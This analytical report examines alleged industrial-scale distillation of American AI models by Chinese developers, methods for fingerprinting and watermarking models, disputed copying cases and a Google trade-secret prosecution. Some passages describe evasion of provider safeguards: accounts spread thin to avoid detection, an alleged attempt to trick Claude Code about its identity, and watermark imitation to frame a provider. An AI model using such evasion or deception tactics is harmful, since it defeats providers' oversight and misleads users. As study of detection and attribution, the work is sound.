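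Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This looks like central control, but ordinary customers also rush to try new models, and a reseller might switch many of them at once. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic had said how quickly its other customers switched.

The number of exchanges is harder to check than the names. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated a developer's requests from those of other customers using the same reseller. If a quarter of the requests it assigned to MiniMax came from other customers, MiniMax's true total would be under 10 million, though it would still account for most of the traffic.

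Anthropic says it gave technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. They may be able to test its conclusions, but the public can't. Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret those conclusions, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and used the same post to argue for them.

### The US government takes up the complaint

OpenAI told Congress that Chinese actors had systematically targeted ChatGPT in a way designed to recreate the whole process of training a model, according to Wildeford in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

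On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In it he promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department also sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

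Axios opened its report on the memorandum by calling the culprits "China-backed". The passage Uren quotes describes them only as "principally based in China" and does not identify a sponsor.

Anthropic also named Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators "affiliated" with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. "Affiliated" could cover contractors as well as employees. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. An office worker who uses Claude regularly might send that many, so a provider that checked accounts one at a time would probably have missed the campaign.

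The numbers grew again in September. According to a wire story carried by ThePrint, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If those accounts produced all the exchanges on the peak day, they averaged roughly 850 each. The dates overlap with those in the June letter, so adding the two totals might count some exchanges twice.

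Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. This traffic should be harder to recognise, because real customers ask about many different things. It is also more ambiguous evidence of distillation, because a company could send its customers' questions to Claude just to give them better answers, and Anthropic would see the same requests whether or not the company trained on the replies.

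### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released on 16 July, performed close to the best American models. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist".

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Some also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which bears on whether distillation is theft but not on whether Moonshot used it.

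Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness World Record by training a frontier model in 15 days. The post is a good argument against the view that K3 is only a copy of Fable, because 15 days is too short to train such a large model from scratch.

But Moonshot didn't have to start from scratch, because a developer can train a nearly finished model a little further on another model's answers. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and only 10,750 examples built from OpenAI outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

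Fable was also older than Xian's dates imply. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions restrictions on Fable 5 that began on 12 June, nearly five weeks before K3's release. That doesn't show that Moonshot had access to Fable then. The short interval limits how much of K3 could have come from Fable, but doesn't rule out some late use of its answers.

The Chinese government made the same argument about timing. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US accusations "lack any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. The ministry did not explicitly deny that Moonshot used Claude's answers. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them.

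*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This supports the ministry's point that borrowing goes both ways. The parallel with the accounts Anthropic described is weaker, because developers release open models for others to use, while Anthropic had refused access to the customers it accused.

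Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### What the September advisory publishes

The US government set out its case most fully in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

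They published details of each company's alleged conduct, including American models it had distilled and skills it had wanted, usually with approximate dates. They also described how the companies disguised their requests and what warning signs a provider should look for.

The agencies published much less about how they knew. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, internet addresses, payment details or count of exchanges. The agencies assert that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", but they give no confidence grade for that statement and don't explain how they connected the data to K3.

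A few details suggest that the agencies have seen more than they published. According to SecureWorld, they say StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts. If true, this is direct evidence that StepFun itself ran the operation. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic could have seen that in its own logs, but StepFun's arrangements among its employees would be harder to observe from outside.

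Other details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Most of the twelve came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, which the company updated during the year, but they don't say so.

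The list for Moonshot has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and it seems to count one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. Such oddities suggest careless drafting, but they don't show that the accusations are false. Without the underlying records, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence has the same problems.

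The agencies also say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, which they don't estimate. Anthropic's February count of 150,000 exchanges doesn't suggest a large cost, since at a dollar each they would add less than 3 per cent. But DeepSeek may have distilled far more from other providers, and the agencies may be thinking of what it would have cost to produce equally good data without American models.

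China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used around the world and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. That complaint is slightly overstated, because the advisory gives dates and model names that can be checked, and some of them are apparently wrong. But readers can't check who sent the requests.

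Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that may face sanctions has good reason to let its government speak for it.

The American developers haven't tested their evidence in court either. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said the developers had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In a lawsuit, the accused companies could have challenged the account records, and a judge might have ordered them to produce their own records.

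### Whether the answers trained a particular model

A provider can't see what happens to an answer after sending it. The form of a request may suggest that the customer wanted training data, and it is hard to think of another reason to collect written-out reasoning in bulk. But the provider can't tell from the request which model the customer went on to train, or whether the answers were good enough to use.

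Some of the traffic may have been unrelated to training. The US agencies say that MiniMax's developers used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve software. If Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges includes that work, it overstates the amount of distillation, though the access still broke Anthropic's rules.

The firmest public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One of them, described by AsiaOne, is an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They scored and refined the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to help train a small model that coordinates other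 AI agents.

Alibaba's researchers almost certainly trained some Qwen models on the outputs of American models, since they described their method openly in these papers and had no reason to make it up. But the April 2025 paper concerns small models and came out a year before the campaign described in Anthropic's June letter, so it doesn't show what happened to the 28.8 million exchanges.

The most direct testimony about Moonshot comes from an anonymous source. In November, a person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's newest models were attractive substitutes, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If the source is right, Moonshot was distilling as company policy, because blocking a few researchers acting alone would hardly have affected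 its schedule. The testimony would still not prove that K3 was trained on Fable's answers. Tests on the finished model might help, but they have their own difficulties.

### Whether distillation explains the quality

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and they base this on how large and sophisticated the campaigns were. This claim is the least well supported part of their case. The size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the answers, but not how much its model improved, because a few thousand well-chosen examples may improve a model more than millions of repetitive ones.

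A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

An article in China's state science newspaper, 科技日报, goes further. *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026) argues that K3 could not have reached its level by distillation, just as copying homework doesn't produce top marks. It cites a technical report in which Moonshot credits new attention designs and other techniques with making K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. It also quotes Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch.

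Hsu's point is a good reply to the idea that K3 is a compressed copy of an American model, but it doesn't exclude distillation. A developer can design a new architecture and then train it partly on answers from another developer's model. The architecture may explain why K3 was efficient to train, and the answers may explain part of its skill at coding.

The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the agencies' explanation very well. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which SCSP's report reproduces, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 but only about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", when Chinese developers had probably already closed much of the gap. By November 2025, after most of a year of alleged mass distillation, the gap had widened again to about 9 points.

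These figures are rough readings from a chart, and the distillation may have begun earlier than the agencies know. The gap might also have grown even wider without distillation. SCSP itself concludes that such data can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to use the computing power or publish the result. The next best option is to watch what happens when they lose access. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. According to Constantin, one person told Reuters that tougher safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. But the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad from 19 November,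 so any further delays will have at least two possible causes.

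## Recognising a stolen or copied model

A developer that suspects a rival of copying can also examine the rival's finished model. Account records don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider, but the model may contain traces of what was used to build it.

A model fingerprint is an unplanned property of a model's weights or outputs that its descendants inherit, so it can expose copies of a model that has been in use for years. A watermark is added on purpose, and it helps only if the developer added it before the model was copied.

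The choice of test depends on the investigator's access to the model and on the kind of copying suspected. Outsiders can inspect the weights of an open-weight model, but they can usually only query a commercial one. A rival may have taken the weights and trained them further, or it may have trained its own weights on the original's answers. Tests that compare weights are designed to detect the first kind of copying and generally miss the second.

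### Comparing weights and activations

The simplest way to compare two models is to treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers and check whether the two lists point in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the direction hardly changes after the main stage of training, even if the model is trained further on new data.

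Comparing weights directly can still miss a copy, because some rearrangements of the weights leave a model's behaviour unchanged. HuRef combines weights into three quantities that stay the same under these rearrangements, and compares those. The owner of a private model can publish its fingerprint as a picture instead of revealing the weights, with a cryptographic proof that the picture was generated honestly.

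Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations instead, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. They give both models the same 200 questions and record the activations at one layer. For each model they then make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of questions. If one model treats questions 3 and 90 as nearly alike, a model made from it should too. The score is called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

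CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the two tables after centring, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are their overall sizes. A score of 1 means the two models arrange the questions in the same pattern.

With Llama 2 7B as the original, models derived from it scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24. Zhang and colleagues also compared REEF with a version of HuRef's measure on models that other developers had made by training Llama 2 further:

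| Derived model | Further training (tokens) | HuRef's measure | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.996 |

REEF is very good at recognising related models, but it may also identify unrelated models as related. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven models, none derived from another, including Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. By their account, REEF treats models as unrelated when they score below 0.5, so it would not have classed any of the 21 pairs as unrelated.

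Part of the problem is that CKA is biased upward when there are only 200 questions and thousands of activations for each. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which a correction reduced to 0.001. But the seven models' scores of 0.61 to 0.80 already include this correction, so the models did resemble one another.

Some of the resemblance comes from shared architecture. When Tang and colleagues kept the seven designs but replaced all the weights with random numbers, most pairs still scored between 0.31 and 0.54. The rest probably comes from training, because developers use much of the same public text for the same purpose and their models seem to organise it in similar ways. In one comparison, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B was slightly closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

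Tang and colleagues propose a rival method, which follows how activations change from layer to layer, so they had a reason to look for REEF's weaknesses. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models with better results. REEF ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. A related pair of models outscored an unrelated pair about 95 per cent of the time in one set of comparisons and about 97 per cent in another. This reproduction rescaled the activations first, and such choices may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, REEF ranked the wrong source first in 7 of 22 cases, so it is useful for finding suspects but not reliable enough to support an accusation.

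Newer methods of comparing weights have done better in their own tests. *SELF* (2025) summarises the attention weights, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another, and measures the distance between two summaries. The distance was below 21 for related models and above 34 for ten unrelated ones. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), a later method from HuRef's lead author, classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs without a mistake. If the pairs were independent, no false alarms in 90 would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

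### Testing for independence

A similarity score doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical test. The test assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the two models started from independent sets of random weights. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if that assumption is true.

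One test relies on the hidden units of a model, the small processing elements inside each layer, having no natural order. Unit 12 of one model has no more in common with unit 12 of an independent model than with unit 3,000. But a developer who trains an existing model further normally leaves every unit in its place. The test pairs each unit of one model with the most similar available unit of the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, and a formula gives the probability of any given amount of agreement.

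A slower version of the test is easier to follow. The tester makes 99 copies of one model, each with its units in a random order, and compares the original and all the copies with the suspect. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/100.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the p-values were below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's usual number format. These descendants included Llemma, even though it had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, according to Zhu and colleagues. Unrelated models had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.25 and 0.60.

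They also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, to see whether such similar models would cause a false alarm. Of 16 p-values from four tests at four stages of training, only one was below 0.05 (0.027), which is about what chance would produce. The comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, which is early in training for a modern model.

The p-value isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent. A developer that screens 10,000 unrelated models and flags every p-value below 0.01 should expect about 100 false alarms. False alarms matter for weaker tests, but hardly at all when the p-values are as small as Llama 2's.

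The exact p-values also require that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has deliberately disguised one of them. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that first matches up the models' activations. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs it produced false alarms at about the expected rate. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build two smaller models.

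None of this helps against distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if one model learned from the other's outputs. If Moonshot trained its own weights on Claude's answers, this kind of test should therefore classify its model as independent of Claude. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. *SELF* reports a distance of only 3.4 between the distilled model and the Qwen model, so the weights reveal which model DeepSeek started from but not which one supplied the answers.

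### With only the suspect's answers

A developer can prepare for this situation by training its model to give a secret response to a secret question. If a suspect model later gives the same response, it probably descends from the original. By the definition above this is a watermark, although many papers call it a fingerprint. It can be very strong evidence, because an unrelated model would produce a random string of 32 ones and zeros by chance only about once in four billion attempts. But the developer has to alter the model before releasing it, and keep the question and response secret. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) instead has the model memorise chosen text, then tests whether a suspect model shows signs of having memorised it too.

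Without a planted response, comparing how two models answer the same prompts is an unreliable way to tell whether one was copied from the other. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' next-word predictions differed, and found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

A better test looks for traces of the order of a model's training data. Models tend to memorise recent examples better than earlier ones, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that copies inherit this pattern. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the original's training examples, then calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the examples' order in the original's training.

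Most developers shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should show no trace of the original model's training order, even if both learned from exactly the same documents. Testing for that order therefore gives exact p-values and avoids the false alarms that shared training data causes in other methods.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many examples to detect them. A correlation of 0.01 over a million examples is about ten standard deviations from zero (0.01 × √1,000,000), a result that chance would produce about once in 10²³ tries. In tests on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

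The test also revealed an unexpected mistake. The documentation for a Pythia model that researchers often use says that its makers removed duplicates from the training data, but the order of the training examples indicates that they trained it on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

A commercial service may return text without probabilities, but Kuditipudi and colleagues still got low p-values when they roughly estimated each probability from a single reply. Sometimes the tester can't question the suspect model and has only text it may have written. One version of the test then looks for phrases shared with the training data, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, or several novels' worth of text. Another retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data for comparison. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, it gave a median p-value of about 0.001,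 but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

These tests are most useful to developers with good records. The developer must know the order of its training data and may not want to show that data to an outside expert. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. Their experiments on other people's models covered fine-tunes and averages of fine-tunes, so they don't show that the pattern would survive distillation into a model with fresh weights.

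### Marks made in advance

A watermark in the weights can show which copy of a model leaked, which a fingerprint can't, because the developer can mark each copy differently. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a forensic mark for stolen weights. The mark is a 128-bit message stored as very small changes to randomly chosen weights. It records a time and a place, such as a data centre or server, which the owner can read if the weights turn up elsewhere.

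Fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits came out wrong after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, and an error-correcting code then recovered the whole message. Adding the mark took about a tenth of a second. But the experiment marked only one layer and used very little fine-tuning; Llemma's was about 600,000 times as long. Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark.

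Developers can also watermark what a model writes. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common scheme in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green words. Anyone with the key can count the green words in a text. If half of all words are green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

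A watermark can help identify distillation only if it passes into a model trained on the marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that it can. With access to the trained model's weights, they detected traces of the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text carried it. Such evidence could connect a provider's answers to a particular rival model if the provider was watermarking its answers at the time. The US agencies did not say whether they had such evidence for Moonshot's K3.

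Later training may weaken the traces. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermark, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a model wasn't stolen or copied.

### Bamboo slips, a leak and a correlation

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images and had supposedly cost less than $500 to train. Users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a free model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University.

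The most telling evidence that Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM was that it could read characters on bamboo slips more than 2,000 years old, and made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. MiniCPM's makers had trained their model to do this with scans and labels that they had not published. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised and withdrew the model. Zhang and colleagues mention MiniCPM-V among models that other developers have fine-tuned or repackaged and presented as their own.

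Llama3-V's skill at reading the slips served as a planted response, though nobody had planted it deliberately. A general ability such as good coding would have been weak evidence because any developer can train for it, but no independent developer had the labelled slips. The shared mistakes strengthened the case, since two models trained separately on correct labels would tend to make different ones. The skill alone shows only that MiniCPM or its unpublished data contributed to Llama3-V, but the matching structure and code made a copy of the weights by far the most likely explanation.

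In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called miqu, and people who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this on X. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues tested the leaked weights. The p-value for the comparison with Llama 2 70B was below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while for Llama 3.1 70B it was an unremarkable 0.57. This strongly supports Mensch's account of how the model began. But Llama 2 belongs to Meta and thousands of people had downloaded it, so the result does not connect miqu to Mistral. That connection still depends on Mistral's own account. According to Mensch, the leaked version also carried a watermark, which might have helped to identify the customer, but he did not say in the post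 whether it had.

No admission has settled the third dispute. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. A few days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI published the paper in which Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B rather than from scratch. The lead author's identity is uncertain. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the writer claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

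At each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, which gave four curves from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed much the same in several models whose makers openly say they built on earlier ones.

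Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's supporters also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that the code for some basic components referred to open-source projects (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*) and that it had licensed and labelled those components properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notices show that Huawei reused code, which is common and often allowed, but they don't show that it reused weights.

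The figure of 0.927 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two curves that both rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly whatever their origin. The p-values that Yoon and colleagues calculated test whether the correlation is zero, and two unrelated models trained in similar ways could easily have a correlation significantly different from zero. Some pairs within the Qwen family, whose members share methods but often not weights, reached about 0.9. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the statistic among fingerprinting methods, but the false-alarm rate is still missing.

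Critics raised objections on HonestAGI's GitHub page, and the group replied with further comparisons. *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's repost of the page after the original disappeared, preserves the reply. The group conceded that one or two kinds of overlap can be a coincidence and that some other models overlap in two of the four matrices. But it argued that Pangu has too many matches for coincidence, including in its bias terms and normalisation weights. These extra matches would be more convincing if they were independent of the first. If Huawei's engineers had copied Qwen's design and training settings, which the reuse of code makes plausible, several patterns might match without any copying of weights.

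HonestAGI also said it had heard from people who claimed to be whistleblowers on Huawei's team, but it could not confirm who they were. The correlation was a good reason to investigate further. HonestAGI could have used a test with a better-understood rate of false alarms before it alleged plagiarism, because Huawei had published the weights and Zhu and colleagues had already described such a test that works across different architectures.

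### Models that give the wrong name

When a model says it is ChatGPT or Claude but comes from another company, that is weak evidence of distillation, though users often take it as proof. The web is now full of text that models wrote. A developer that collects web pages in bulk will get many in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and its own model may learn to do the same.

Mistakes of this kind are common. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. The rate was 77 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 27 per cent for StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. US agencies accuse all three companies, among others, of distillation. But Mercury 2, from an American company, reached 23 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave another model's name when asked in Chinese.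 The test left out 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions, which might have included the model's name.

ZenMux's *Data Explorer* covers 48 models in ten languages. Of 50,700 answers about which company made the model, 84.5 per cent were correct and 8.2 per cent named another company. OpenAI was the company most often named by mistake, and DeepSeek's models made this kind of mistake most often. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would OpenAI's long presence on the web.

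Suppose that 80 per cent of distilled models and 35 per cent of others give a wrong name at least once. A wrong name would then raise an investigator's suspicion of distillation from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent (0.80 / 1.15). If the developer has trained its model to give the right name, the absence of mistakes is even weaker evidence that the model was not distilled.

### False claims of ownership

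Honest testers can be wrong, and an accuser may also be dishonest. FIT-Print, a paper cited by Tang and colleagues, showed that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false ownership claims. Many fingerprint tests check only whether the suspect's model responds as the accuser's does. If the accuser chooses the test after seeing the suspect's model, a match may prove nothing. Out of 1,000 possible tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about ten would match an innocent model. FIT-Print addresses this by using a fingerprint with a target fixed in advance.

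Watermarks have a similar weakness. Yoon and colleagues cite attacks in which someone imitates an innocent provider's watermark to get that provider blamed. A watermark in a piece of text is therefore better evidence if few people could have learned to imitate it.

A court or regulator could ask the accuser to deposit its test with a third party before the suspect model comes out, and then have the third party run it on that model and many unrelated ones. The same precaution would suit the test based on training order, because its p-value is meaningful only if the developer recorded the order honestly. HuRef's cryptographic proof shows outsiders only that the owner calculated a fingerprint correctly, and a correct fingerprint can still resemble an unrelated model's.

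### The thief and the hidden copy

Even a perfect match identifies only the model. If a company published a model descended from OpenAI's private weights, OpenAI would know that a copy had got out, but not whether the company had stolen it, bought it from the thief or found it on a forum. Many people can copy and share the same weights, as they did with Llama's after the 2023 leak. A forensic mark could narrow the search to one server and a period of time, but investigators would still need login records and other evidence to identify the intruder.

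The tests also require access to the models. Only the owner of a closed model has the original weights, so outsiders can't repeat a weight comparison unless the owner lets a trusted expert see them. If the suspect offers its model only through a website, testers can run only the weaker tests on its answers, and the suspect can end those by closing the tester's account.

If the thief never releases the copy, investigators have nothing to test. This may be the usual case if Banerjee is right about who steals weights. An intelligence service could run stolen weights on its own computers for years without showing the public any of their output. A fingerprint or watermark could reveal the theft only if someone gained access to those computers, for example under an agreement that allowed inspections.

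## From a person to a company or a state

A developer can identify who took its secrets and still not know who wanted them. The ByteDance intern, for example, seems to have acted out of a private grievance. In 2026, American judges ruled on alleged thefts from Google and xAI. Both accusations failed where they extended beyond the employee, to the Chinese state in Google's case and to a rival company in xAI's.

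### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he copied internal documents to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The count had grown during the case from more than 500 files to more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The documents described Google's hardware and software for training AI, covering its own AI chips, its custom network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

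Google found most of this by accident. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company noticed in early December 2023 that Ding, then in China, had uploaded files to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of work done at Google, and signed a statement that no copies remained. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched older records of Ding's network activity and found a year of earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China.

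The oldest of those records had been in Google's logs for about 19 months. Once Google looked, it easily identified the operator, because the documents had gone from an employee's work account to the same employee's personal account.

Ding's links to Chinese companies were also fairly clear. One, Rongshu, had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. Ding founded another, Zhisuan, in 2023, and it proposed to train large AI models. Business Today reports that company documents described a plan to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, gave Zhisuan seed funding in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

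The evidence of a link to the Chinese state was weaker. The Justice Department alleged that Ding had shown Zhisuan's employees slides about China's policy of promoting its AI industry. Ding had also prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised that Zhisuan's product would help China match international standards of computing infrastructure.

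### Why the espionage convictions failed

Prosecutors sorted the documents into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

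Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that the theft was not espionage because no government had sponsored or coordinated it. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute requires no such involvement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had to show only what Ding intended, without proving that the Chinese government had taken part.

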